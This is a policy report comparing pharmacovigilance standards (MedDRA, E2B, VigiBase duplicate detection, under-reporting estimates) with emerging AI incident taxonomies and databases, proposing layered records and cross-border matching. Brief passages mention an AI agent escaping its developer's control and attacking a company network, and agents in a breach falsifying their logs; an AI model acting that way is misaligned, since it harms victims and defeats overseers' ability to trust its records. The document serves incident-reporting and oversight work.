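ICH owns MedDRA and pays a dedicated organisation to maintain it. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, who all work for that organisation, describe the process in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025). Users propose new terms or corrections online, and the organisation's medical officers, including an international panel, review each proposal. New versions come out in English on 1 March and 1 September, and in 23 other languages two weeks later. Regulators use MedDRA for free, while companies pay according to their turnover.

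The editors can also release terms between scheduled updates. The version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so they released 68 on 19 April. Each update takes coordination, because everyone who exchanges reports has to change over together. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) tells companies to agree on the exact date with the organisations they exchange reports with.

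Before it adopted MedDRA, the WHO programme used UMC's own dictionary, WHO-ART, which had only about 2,000 preferred terms. Freppel, Benis and colleagues (2026) give an example of why that was too few in *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases*. Coders used the WHO-ART term "interstitial pneumonia" sometimes for unusual infections and sometimes for lung scarring unrelated to infection. MedDRA first appeared in 1999, and regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted it. UMC stopped maintaining WHO-ART in 2015, and all events in VigiBase now have MedDRA codes. But recoding can't restore a distinction the original coder never made, so some of the ambiguity in the oldest reports is probably permanent.

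ICH began in 1990 as a group of regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2015 it became an association under Swiss law, partly so that other regulators could join. China's regulator joined in 2017 and won a seat on the management committee the following year. A regulator seeking full membership must first put a few basic ICH guidelines into force, and then others, including E2B and MedDRA, over the following years. China therefore adopted the common vocabulary in stages and gained a vote on future changes to it, without having to copy American or European drug law.

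### Where the common standards fall short

Freppel and colleagues tested how consistently people use MedDRA. They compared the preferred terms in VigiBase reports of interstitial lung disease for the five drugs most often involved, by country, year and type of reporter. In France and Japan, "interstitial lung disease" made up between 55% and 96% of the terms, depending on the drug. "Pneumonitis", a general word for inflammation of the lung, was more common in American and German reports. Patients and other lay reporters also favoured "pneumonitis". The term "immune-mediated lung disease", which appeared around 2019, came almost entirely from health professionals.

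These differences can hide much of the evidence. For everolimus, a drug for cancer and organ transplants, coders chose "interstitial lung disease" 1,581 times and "pneumonitis" 1,678 times. An analyst who searched only for the first term would miss the larger group. Of 22 published studies that Freppel and colleagues could read in full, 11 relied on individual preferred terms, and only six checked whether a different choice of reports or terms changed the result.

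The study compared labels and did not re-examine patients, so it can't show how much of the difference is error. French and American doctors may diagnose the same lung condition differently, and Japanese doctors have been especially alert to the disease since a cancer drug, gefitinib, caused a scandal there. But an earlier study found similar national habits in 2005, and twenty years of using a common dictionary have not removed them.

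A simpler problem with the format is that organisations upgrade at different times. Since 1 October 2026 the FDA has accepted only E2B(R3) from companies that file reports on marketed drugs through its electronic gateway. UMC still stored VigiBase reports in the older R2 format when Barrett and colleagues published their study that month. Somebody therefore has to convert reports, which can lose information. For example, R3 records seriousness for each event, while R2 records it once for the whole case. If a patient had a rash and a stroke, the R2 version may not show which was serious. Even a shared version needs upkeep. *E2B(R3) Q&As* (2025), on the website of the Japanese regulator, PMDA, still clarifies how to fill in particular fields.

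### The vocabularies for AI incidents

There is no common vocabulary for AI incidents, but there are several competing ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) groups them by what they classify. Some describe the harm. The framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

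Other taxonomies describe the cause of an incident. MIT's second taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) records what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. GMF coders also mark each label as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only source is a newspaper.

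The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, MIT and GMF taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety can be useful because the taxonomies address different questions. That is fair for the upper levels of a vocabulary, where MedDRA also allows several groupings of the same terms. It is less convincing at the lowest level, where someone has to code every record using the same set of basic terms before anyone can regroup the records. Nobody has yet applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

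The databases also have different fields. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by submitting an incident to both and downloading their public data as of May 2024. They found only six fields in common: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). The table shows their comparison alongside the OECD's proposed common framework.

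| Field | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | Yes | Yes | Not among its 29 fields |
| Title and description | Yes | Yes | Mandatory |
| Date | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Developer and deployer | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Who was harmed | Yes | No | Optional |
| Country and sector | No | Yes | Optional |
| Name of the system | No | Yes | Optional, with the version |
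| Type of harm | Only in add-on taxonomies | Yes, for paying members | Mandatory |
| Severity | No | No | Mandatory |

Of the six fields the databases share, a computer can compare only the date and the names of two organisations. Each database assigns its own numbers, and titles and descriptions are free text.

The databases also differ in which events they collect. AIAAIC had more than 2,200 entries by late 2026 and a harm taxonomy with 69 subcategories, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). One entry concerns smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. Agarwal and Nene's companion paper, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), treats its inclusion as a mistake because no AI application produced the smog. But the OECD's definition covers environmental harm that the *development* of AI indirectly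 causes, so a reasonable editor could include it.

The OECD framework is the most serious attempt at a common form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gathered 88 possible fields from four existing schemes and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Authorities that adopt the framework can make more of the 29 mandatory.

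The choice of mandatory fields is odd by drug safety standards, because an OECD report can be complete without naming the AI system, its developer, the date or the country. Perset and colleagues wanted a short form that anyone could fill in, and a member of the public often won't know which model was behind a chatbot. The form could follow E2B by requiring an answer for each of these fields but accepting "unknown". That would at least distinguish reporters who didn't know from those who skipped the question.

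### How often coders agree

Researchers have measured agreement on AI incident labels only a few times. They mostly use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the total number of different labels they used. If one coder chooses "financial harm" and "privacy" and another chooses "financial harm" and "fraud", they share one label out of three, for an index of 0.33.

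*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents. Three of its authors labelled five incidents, with an average agreement index of 0.71. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a newer language model labelled how organisations had responded to incidents and scored 0.76 against one human annotator and 0.81 against another. It chose exactly the same set of labels as they did in about half the records.

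These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about how an international system would perform. Five incidents is a tiny sample, and the three coders had helped to design the taxonomy. In the 2026 study, everyone worked from a list of actions already extracted from the articles, which removed one source of disagreement. Nobody seems to have given the same incident to coders in Beijing, Brussels and Washington. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because each brought their own cultural and personal experience. The history of lung disease in VigiBase suggests that national habits would add to this variation.

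### Keeping facts apart from causes and laws

E2B works across borders largely because a sender can describe an event without first deciding what caused it or which law applies. The OECD framework is weaker here because its mandatory question about how the AI system relates to the incident offers a single list that includes "direct cause", "human error" and "failure to comply with legal frameworks". Choosing the last option requires a legal conclusion, which may differ between countries. If a shopping assistant passes customers' addresses to an advertiser, that may be illegal in one country and legal in another. Reporters in the two countries would then tick different boxes for the same conduct, though both could agree that "the assistant sent customers' addresses to an advertiser".

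An AI incident record should have three layers. The first describes what the system did and what harm followed, in terms a witness could confirm. The second gives the suspected cause, who made that judgement and when, and may stay empty for weeks. In the third, each national authority records whether its own law required a report and whether that law was broken. Governments could exchange the factual layer routinely, add the causal layer when they have one, and keep the legal layer within their own countries.

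Parts of this already exist. The reporting template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for describing observable behaviour, with an instruction to "avoid causal explanations" there. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of incidents involving AI agents, goes further by recording separately who acted, whether anyone suffered real harm and how the event became public. It also gives each record a permanent number and marks whatever the source does not establish as missing.

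The separation makes a large difference to the rate of harm. Of 487 records, 184 involved real harm. Researchers who demonstrated or privately disclosed a weakness produced 285 of the records, and only five of those involved real harm. The other 202 were attacks seen in actual use or failures with no attacker, and 179 of them involved real harm. A database with a single "incident" category would group the deletion of a company's database with a laboratory demonstration.

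Facts are not always easy to isolate, though. In 113 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues marked it as debatable who had acted. MedDRA has the same difficulty with terms such as "immune-mediated lung disease" and "pulmonary toxicity", which imply a cause and which coders in different countries and professions use unevenly. An AI vocabulary should avoid such terms at its lowest levels. "Sent a message the user had not approved" is better than "misaligned behaviour" or "prompt injection attack".

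The layers can still be used for discrimination, though critics could reasonably say they don't work for harms that seem to exist only because a law defines them. A record can state that hiring software rejected 60% of women and 45% of men with similar qualifications, and leave each country to decide whether this was unlawful. Political speech is harder, because a Chinese authority could report that a chatbot produced text its operator had told it to block, but it may not want to share the text, and an American agency may not want to receive it. A common vocabulary helps agencies understand each other's reports, but any unwillingness to exchange information is a larger problem.

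Someone also has to decide which events get a term. If China and the United States both used the vocabulary, both would probably insist on a say in that decision, and ICH is a precedent for giving them one. The terms would need regular updates. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI technologies from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Terms for behaviour should last longer, because people will still understand "payment to the wrong person" whatever kind of model made the payment.

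### Naming the product

WHODrug can give a medicine one name because every tablet of a given product has practically the same contents. AI products change often, and two companies can sell assistants that run on the same model and behave quite differently. To know what was running, an investigator needs at least:

- the application and the organisation that deployed it
- the model and its exact version
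- the system prompt, which is the deployer's standing instructions to the model
- the tools the model could use, such as email or a payment system, and its permissions in each
- the safeguards that were switched on, such as content filters or a human who approves large payments

The Hugging Face breach shows why an incident report should include more than the model's name. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's filters for its test, so a record that listed only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have suggested that ordinary customers were using the same configuration.

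Existing proposals, including three that Sidhu and colleagues compare, each cover part of this list. The European Commission's draft template identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, which would suit a hospital scanner. CSET asks for technical documents such as model cards, which usually describe a model as it was at release. The OECD framework includes the system's level of autonomy and whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues' own template requires the model's name and version and has a field for the deployment configuration, including links to outside tools.

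The hierarchy in WHODrug could still be useful. The application would correspond to the brand name and the underlying model to the active substance, with the model's family and developer above it. If a small company adapted a freely downloadable model, its product would keep a link to the original. An analyst could then search for reports about one shop's assistant or about everything built on the same model. The comparison is limited, because a new system prompt may change a model's behaviour entirely, whereas the instructions on a box of paracetamol don't change how the drug acts.

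Companies will also want to keep their system prompts secret. One solution is to report a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the prompt's text and changes if the text changes. Two reports with the same fingerprint involve the same prompt, and nobody has to reveal it. But a fingerprint can't show that two prompts are nearly the same, and it would change every day if the prompt included the date. Deployers would have to leave such details out of the calculation, or instead number each configuration and keep a copy for investigators.

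Press reports seldom contain these details, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data about their own systems. A user can name the application and the deployer can supply the prompt and tools, but sometimes only the developer knows the exact version.

### An invented example

The following incident is invented. An online shop in Country A uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent runs on model M, which its developer updates from version 4.1 to 4.2. Over the next three days the agent sends 214 refunds, worth €19,000, to the wrong accounts. The table shows how the shop might report this on day 3 and again on day 24.

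| Part of the record | Day 3 | Day 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's words | "It said my refund had gone through, but the money went to a stranger" | Unchanged |
| Lowest level term | Refund sent to wrong account | Unchanged |
| Preferred term | Payment to unintended recipient | Unchanged |
| High level term | Incorrect payment | Unchanged |
| High level group term | Wrong person or account affected by an agent's action | Unchanged |
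| Top class | Actions on outside systems | Unchanged |
| Harm | Financial; number of customers unknown | 214 customers; €19,000 misdirected, €16,000 recovered |
| Product | Shop's refund agent; model M, version unknown; can issue refunds up to €500 without approval | Model M 4.2, previously 4.1; same prompt, tools and refund limit |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | M 4.2 filled in an optional account field that M 4.1 had left blank |
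| Legal status | For each authority to complete | Country A: no report required. Country B: report required |

The cause is open to dispute. When the agent left the account field blank, the payment system returned the money to the customer's original card. The new model instead filled the field with account numbers from old messages, some of which belonged to other people. The shop may blame the developer for changing the model's behaviour, while the developer may blame the shop for leaving a risky field open and not testing the update. Under the OECD's list, one could choose "direct cause" and the other "human error", and both choices would be defensible. They would still agree that the agent paid the wrong people.

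Suppose a hotel chain in Country B reports in the same week that its booking agent, also on M 4.2, has cancelled the wrong guests' rooms. The preferred term is different because this case involves a cancelled room rather than a payment. But both events belong to the same high level group, which covers agent actions that affect the wrong person or account, and both records list the same model version. An official who searches at that level will find them together. If Country A had filed its case under human error and Country B under consumer law, the two records would have shared no code.

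The example also depends on someone knowing that the model had changed. Many developers offer a model name that always points to the latest version, and a shop that uses it may not notice an update. Its report would still read "version unknown" on day 24 unless the developer filed a follow-up under the same case number.

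## Finding duplicate reports

If the developer in that example filed its follow-up under a new number, the database would count one incident as two. Drug databases have the same problem. Duplicates are unlinked reports about the same adverse event in the same patient, and they can make a safe drug look dangerous or hide a real signal.

### How one patient becomes several reports

If a woman dies in hospital after taking a new heart drug, the hospital doctor, the hospital pharmacist, her family doctor and her husband may each report the death without knowing that the others have. For *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (Tregunno, Fink and colleagues, 2014), staff at three national centres checked suspected duplicates from VigiBase against their own files. Reports from independent sources accounted for 26% of the confirmed duplicates in the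 UK, 38% in Spain and 63% in Denmark.

Other duplicates were follow-up reports. A hospital might report a case of kidney failure in March and send the biopsy result in May, and if nobody links the two, the database records one patient as two. Unlinked follow-ups caused 32% of the confirmed duplicates in Spain and 16% in the UK. Another 35% of the UK duplicates arose because a database update had changed the reference numbers of existing cases. VigiBase received some of these cases twice, although the UK's own database held them only once.

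Published cases are especially likely to be reported more than once. When a doctor describes a reaction in a journal, every company that sells the suspected drug may have to report it, and regulators screen the same journals.

Companies also send each case to several regulators. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (2023) covers seven companies that sent 2.5 million versions of case reports in 7.6 million submissions over three years, an average of three submissions per version. At the median company, 30% of recipients had missed at least one version of a case by the sixth version, so two regulators can hold different accounts of the same patient.

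The largest overlap is between whole databases. Panajotovikj and Mestres estimate that VigiBase and FAERS shared about 11.1 million reports at the end of 2025. The WHO programme intends most of this overlap, which causes trouble only when an analyst combines the two databases. The figure is approximate. They compared nine fields, including drug, event, age and sex, and tolerated one small difference in some of them. They treated a field that was blank in both reports as a match, so two sparse reports of nausea after the same drug could be counted as one patient. Duplicates that listed different sexes for the same patient would be counted as separate people.

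### How common duplicates are

Nobody knows the true rate of duplication in VigiBase or FAERS. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 58 papers and guidelines, and only five of them measured duplication. The table shows their main estimates and a later one by FDA staff from *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025).

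| Reports examined | Share of duplicates | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase, 2000–2010 | 2.5% | Suspected duplicates; half the reports had too little detail to check |
| VigiBase, published cases only, 2000–2010 | 11% | The same |
| FAERS, up to 2000 | 5–20% | A wide range, and an old one |
| FAERS, published cases only, early 2021 | 66–87% | Mostly due to companies' duty to report the same articles |
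| VigiBase, heart inflammation with clozapine | 8% (287 of 3,572) | One drug and one event |
| FAERS, low platelet counts with quinine | 20% (28 of 141) | One drug and one event |
| FAERS, reports from 12 FDA safety reviews | 39% (901 of 2,297) | A convenience sample |

The 2.5% estimate from Tregunno and colleagues leaves out most American reports, because only 33% of them had enough detail for the software to check, compared with 92% of Japanese reports. Some of the suspected duplicates were also false alarms. When national centres checked a sample, they judged 86% of the suspected British duplicates to be confirmed or likely, but only 33% of the Spanish ones. Kiguba and colleagues apply the 2.5% to the whole database to get about 750,000 duplicates, which assumes that sparse reports are duplicated as often as detailed ones.

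National duplicate rates ranged from 0.7% in Spain to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic. A low rate can mean that duplicates were removed earlier. In Spain, staff in regional centres were already removing many by hand before they passed reports on.

The FDA sample better shows what duplicates look like. Two reviewers read every report, and a third person settled disagreements. The share of duplicates ranged from none in one safety review to 94% in another, and the largest set contained 21 reports of one case. Only 16% of the 237 sets matched on all seven fields that Janiczak and colleagues compared. The reports in a set nearly always gave the same country and sex, but their MedDRA terms differed in 71% of sets. A program that looked only for identical reports would miss most of these sets.

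### Scoring a pair of reports

For over a decade, UMC has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicates in VigiBase. Barrett and colleagues published a new version in October 2026. Their study covered about 27 million drug reports, which form about 360 trillion pairs. To save time, the program compares two reports only if they share at least one active substance and at least one of MedDRA's top-level classes.

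It then scores how well the two reports agree. For most fields, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

score = log₂ (probability of these values if both reports describe the same case ÷ probability if the cases are unrelated)

Statisticians call this the hit-miss model, because it treats each recorded value as a hit (correct), a miss (an error) or a blank.

If 1 in 10,000 reports names a certain drug, the chance that two reports of unrelated cases both name it is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000. If the two reports describe the same case without errors, the chance is 1/10,000, because both reports name the same drugs. A match on this drug is therefore 10,000 times as likely for duplicates, and it adds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A match on a drug that 1 in 20 reports names adds only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. Each bit doubles the odds that the two reports are duplicates. The program's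 actual rewards are slightly lower because it allows for errors.

If two reports differ on a field, the program subtracts points from their score. The penalty is smaller for fields on which known duplicates disagree more often. A different event therefore subtracts less than a different drug, because coders often choose different terms for the same event. A blank field leaves the score unchanged. Ages or dates that nearly match can still add points, and the program reduces the score for drugs and events that often occur together.

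Here is a simplified example with invented frequencies, for two pairs of reports that differ only in the drug.

| Field | Pair with a rare drug | Pair with a common drug |
|---|---|---|
| Same drug (1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20) | +13.3 | +4.3 |
| Same event (1 in 200) | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Same day of onset within ten years | +11.8 | +11.8 |
| Same sex | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Age missing from one report | 0 | 0 |
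| Total | 33.7 | 24.7 |

Both totals must be weighed against how rare duplicates are among all possible pairs. Barrett and colleagues' program found 2.63 true duplicates per billion random pairs of drug reports, or one in 380 million. If the program had found every duplicate, a pair would need about 28.5 bits of evidence to reach even odds. On that assumption, the odds are about 38 to 1 in favour of a duplicate with the rare drug and about 13 to 1 against with the common drug.

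The older version of vigiMatch added up the scores and flagged any pair above a threshold. The new version learns from examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence, using a support vector machine, a standard method that looks for the widest gap between two groups. It has separate models for drugs and vaccines. It also collects every date in a report, including those in the free text, and counts dates within a few days of each other as evidence of a duplicate.

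The program rejects a pair if age, sex and dates together count against it, however well the drugs and events match. As a result, it sometimes rejects real duplicates. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes two reports about the same man. His age was 48 in both narratives but 42 in the age field of one report. The program rejected the pair, although its total score was high enough to flag it.

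### How well the new version works

Barrett and colleagues trained and tested the program on pairs of reports that UMC staff had labelled by hand, 946 of them duplicates and 871 non-duplicates. They used 60% of the pairs for training, 30% for adjusting the model and 10% for the final test. They added millions of random pairs as further examples of non-duplicates. As an outside check, they also tested the program on confirmed duplicates that the American, British, Dutch and Spanish drug safety bodies supplied from their own databases. They did not use these duplicates for training.

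| | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall (share of known duplicates that it flags) | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

UMC had stopped using the older version on vaccines because it raised too many false alarms, so the vaccine results have no comparison.

The recall figures are better evidence of progress than the precision figures, since the new version found more duplicates in every test set of drug reports. To measure precision, a doctor on the team checked 100 flagged pairs per model. With samples of that size, each precision figure for drug reports has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gap between 41% and 54%. Many of the pairs wrongly flagged as duplicates were still related in some way, such as reports from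 the same study.

Most of the British, Dutch and Spanish duplicates were also easy to find, because one report included the other's case number and the program uses that clue. Barrett and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that clue, and the new version still performed better than the old one.

### Common in one country, rare in the world

The older version measured how rare a drug or event was across all of VigiBase, which penalised countries where medical practice differs from the global average. If a malaria drug appears in 1 of 10,000 reports worldwide but in a quarter of one country's reports, a match on that drug adds 13.3 bits of evidence that two reports are duplicates when calculated from the global rate, but only 2 bits when calculated from the national rate.

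Barrett and colleagues tested this on every possible pair of reports from two African countries. In one country, with 19,042 reports, the older version flagged 42,933 pairs. Removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's contribution. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. The new version, which uses each country's own frequencies, flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 the doctor checked were real duplicates. In the other country, 13 of the 15 pairs checked for the new version were real. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the drop in flagged pairs is large enough to take seriously.

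Vaccination campaigns cause a similar problem everywhere, because many people of the same age receive the same product on the same day. In an example from Tregunno and colleagues, the older program flagged reports about two 12-year-old girls in Spain as duplicates. Both girls had headaches, flushing and skeletal pain on 27 October 1998 after a hepatitis B vaccine.

### What anonymity costs

National centres usually know more about a patient than they send to Uppsala. For example, VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials. Barrett and colleagues found that some of the confirmed duplicates from national databases had too little information in VigiBase for even a human expert to recognise them.

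Removing details can also create false matches. European rules allow a company to replace a patient's initials with the word "PRIVACY", and a program that reads the word as actual initials will treat thousands of patients as having the same ones. UMC's program treats such words as blanks.

Central matching is still worthwhile. The British centre had previously missed 60% of the duplicates that the three national centres confirmed or thought likely in 2014, and the Spanish centre had missed 89%, although both had fuller records and their own software. Their programs used fixed rules and tended to flag far more pairs, which left staff less time to examine each one.

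### Duplicate, linked and recurring AI incidents

In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, which groups articles by event, held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or more than four per incident. Drug regulators group reports in much the same way, merging duplicates into a master report and keeping the originals for reference. This structure would suit official AI reports too, because a reviewer who merges two by mistake can separate them again.

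Different laws will also produce duplicate reports. Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of an AI agent, which breaks into the network of a chemical company in China. The company also uses that network to run a plant in France, where a worker is injured. The developer may have to report to New York, California and the EU's AI Office, each with its own deadline. The Chinese company may have to tell its own authorities, and may not know which model attacked it. This could produce four records of one event, with different dates, authors and levels of detail.

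A single fault can also cause many separate incidents. In the refund example, an update to model M led a shop's agent to pay the wrong people and a hotel's agent to cancel the wrong rooms. These incidents are not duplicates, and merging them would hide how far the fault had spread. An AI database should therefore record how incidents are related.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
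| Duplicate | Two records of the same event | The shop and its bank both report the 214 wrong refunds | Merge them and count one incident |
| Linked | Separate events with a known common origin | The shop's refunds and the hotel's cancellations | Keep both, connect them and investigate the cause together |
| Recurring | A known fault causes harm again | Wrong refunds resume a month after the developer announced a fix | Add a new incident and connect it to the earlier one |

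UMC's reviewers use a category for reports that are "otherwise related", such as those about members of one family or the same contaminated batch. Under their guideline, reports about children vaccinated together in one school class count as related, but reports that only share a national campaign do not. By the same reasoning, two AI incidents should not count as linked just because they involved the same popular model, without some evidence of a shared fault, attacker or update.

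A single AI incident is harder to define than a single drug case, which has one patient. The refund agent, for example, made 214 wrong payments over three days. Counting each payment as an incident would let one shop dominate the database, while counting the whole update as one incident would hide what happened at the hotel. A workable rule would be to count one incident per deployed system and continuous episode, and to record the number of people affected.

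### What a shared case number can do

Kiguba and colleagues recommend that everyone use E2B's worldwide case number as the main identifier for a drug case. For AI, the first authority to receive a report could issue a number, and the developer would quote it in every later report about the same event. Authorities could then find most of the duplicates created when one company reports an event under several laws.

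Experience with drug reports suggests two limits to matching reports by case number. People have to copy the number correctly and leave it unchanged, which did not happen in the British database update. The number also has to be unique across organisations. Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs of reports in VigiBase through a field for earlier case numbers, and a preliminary check suggested that about 76% of such links were correct. Some organisations used plain numbers that others also used, so the team accepted only numbers that began with a country code or similar prefix.

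A case number also can't link reports from people who don't know about each other. Hugging Face, for example, could not have quoted an OpenAI case number when it announced its breach. Only comparing the two companies' accounts could have linked them.

UMC's program only compares reports that share a product, so it would not have compared a report about an "unidentified AI agent" with one about GPT-5.6 Sol. For AI incidents, it would need to compare every pair of reports, which is feasible because AI databases are small. The AI Incident Database's 5,300 reports form about 14 million pairs, and UMC's system compares roughly a billion pairs a second. The program should also treat "unidentified AI agent" as a blank, like "PRIVACY", or it would match all reports of unexplained attacks with each other.

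### Which details would have to cross borders

To find duplicates among reports from different countries, a shared service would need at least:

- all existing case numbers
- the start and end of the event in a common time zone, with a margin of error
- the countries where the system ran and where the harm occurred
- the application, model and version, or "unknown"
- the basic term for what the system did
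- the type of organisation affected and the approximate number of people harmed

Exact times would be especially useful. If incidents were spread evenly over a year, agreement on the day would add about 8.5 bits, and agreement on the hour about 13. Computer logs often record times to the second, but a victim may notice an intrusion days late, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs. The program would therefore have to accept near matches, as UMC's does for dates.

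The victim's name would probably help most in finding duplicates, but it is also the detail a government would be least willing to give a rival. Governments could instead exchange a code calculated from the victim's web address. This would offer limited protection, because a foreign agency could calculate the codes for every well-known company and look for a match.

Matching in two stages, as Tregunno and colleagues did, would be safer. The shared service would flag suspected duplicates using the limited fields, and the authorities concerned would check them against their full files. In 2014, British staff took about six hours to check 100 groups of suspected duplicates, and Spanish staff took 18 hours for 276. AI incidents may take longer, especially if two governments must agree on how much to tell each other about a victim. If they can't agree, the service could leave the pair marked as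 a suspected duplicate, so that analysts can calculate totals with the pair counted as one incident and as two.

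## Missing reports and missing usage figures

Databases count some drug reactions twice because of duplicate reports, but far more reactions never reach a database. Analysts also rarely know how many people took a drug. Both problems are worse for AI, where most of the public record of incidents comes from the news.

### Measuring what nobody reported

Researchers estimate how many reports are missing by comparing the official count with a more thorough one. They usually get the thorough count through intensive monitoring, such as going through the records of every patient on a ward, and then check how many of the reactions they found had reached the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82%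 to 98%.

That range makes it hard to correct the totals. The true number of reactions is about 17 times the reported number if 94% are missing, but between five and six times if 82% are missing and 50 times if 98% are. An analyst who multiplied every count by 17 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Doctors do not reliably report even serious reactions. In the general practice studies that counted serious reactions separately, a median of 80% of them went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes two extremes in reporting. Canada's national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6%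 of 81 severe skin reactions.

Another method, capture-recapture, works when neither count is complete. Ecologists invented it to count animals. They mark and release the ones they catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, applied it to drug-induced kidney injuries at a French hospital in the first half of 2019. Their search of the hospital's records found 445 cases. The national drug safety database held 36 cases from the same hospital and period, 27 of which were also found in the records search.

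The hospital search had therefore found 27 of the 36 cases in the national database, or 75%. If it found the same share of all cases, then 445 is 75% of the total:

total ≈ 445 × 36 ÷ 27 ≈ 593

The two sources together listed 454 different cases out of an estimated 593, so about 139 appeared in neither. The national database held 36 cases, or 6.1% of the estimated total, although French law requires health professionals to report.

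This calculation assumes that a case in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second, which is doubtful here. The most severe grade accounted for 53% of the injuries in the national database and 18% of those found only in the hospital's records. If severe cases are also easier to find in hospital records, the overlap is larger than the calculation assumes and the true total is above 593. Rey and colleagues had only two sources, so they could not test the assumption statistically.

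Japan allows a third comparison, because its regulator makes the manufacturers of some new drugs enrol every patient until they reach a set number, and after that relies on ordinary reports. Ito and Narukawa (2022), in *Estimation of the Under-Reporting of Suspected Serious Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, studied 35 drugs for which this enrolment had ended. After allowing for existing trends, they found a median drop of 60% in reported cases of serious reactions. The drop was statistically significant for 24 drugs when all serious reactions were counted, but for only six when deaths were counted alone. Deaths were few, however, so a real drop would have been harder to detect.

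The Japanese figure is not directly comparable with the 94%, though it looks much better. Most of the 35 drugs were for cancer, and doctors watch those closely. The study also counted only serious reactions, and it measured a fall in reports, which could partly reflect a change in the number of patients.

### Why people stay silent, and what changes that

Some health professionals fail to recognise adverse reactions. In a Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 people who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had noticed a reaction. Others don't know how or where to report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reports that about a third of health professionals there did not know how. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led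 multi-component intervention* reports that only 10% of community pharmacists in one Saudi province had heard of the national centre. Ito and Narukawa, citing an earlier review, add lack of time and indifference as reasons for not reporting.

Publicity can overcome several of these obstacles at once. A news story that links a drug to strokes gives a doctor who has just treated a stroke a reason to suspect the drug, and it may teach patients that they can report too. Reports can then rise even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. COVID-19 vaccines account for 57.8% of all reports in VAERS, the American vaccine database, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. These vaccines were very widely used and heavily publicized, and researchers cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of use with the reports alone.

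Training has the best evidence of any remedy for missing reports. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled five randomised trials and found that training multiplied the odds of a report by 4.7. Workshops had the largest effect, multiplying the odds by 6.3. The result for telephone calls was too uncertain to show a benefit, and letters made no clear difference in a separate Swedish trial.

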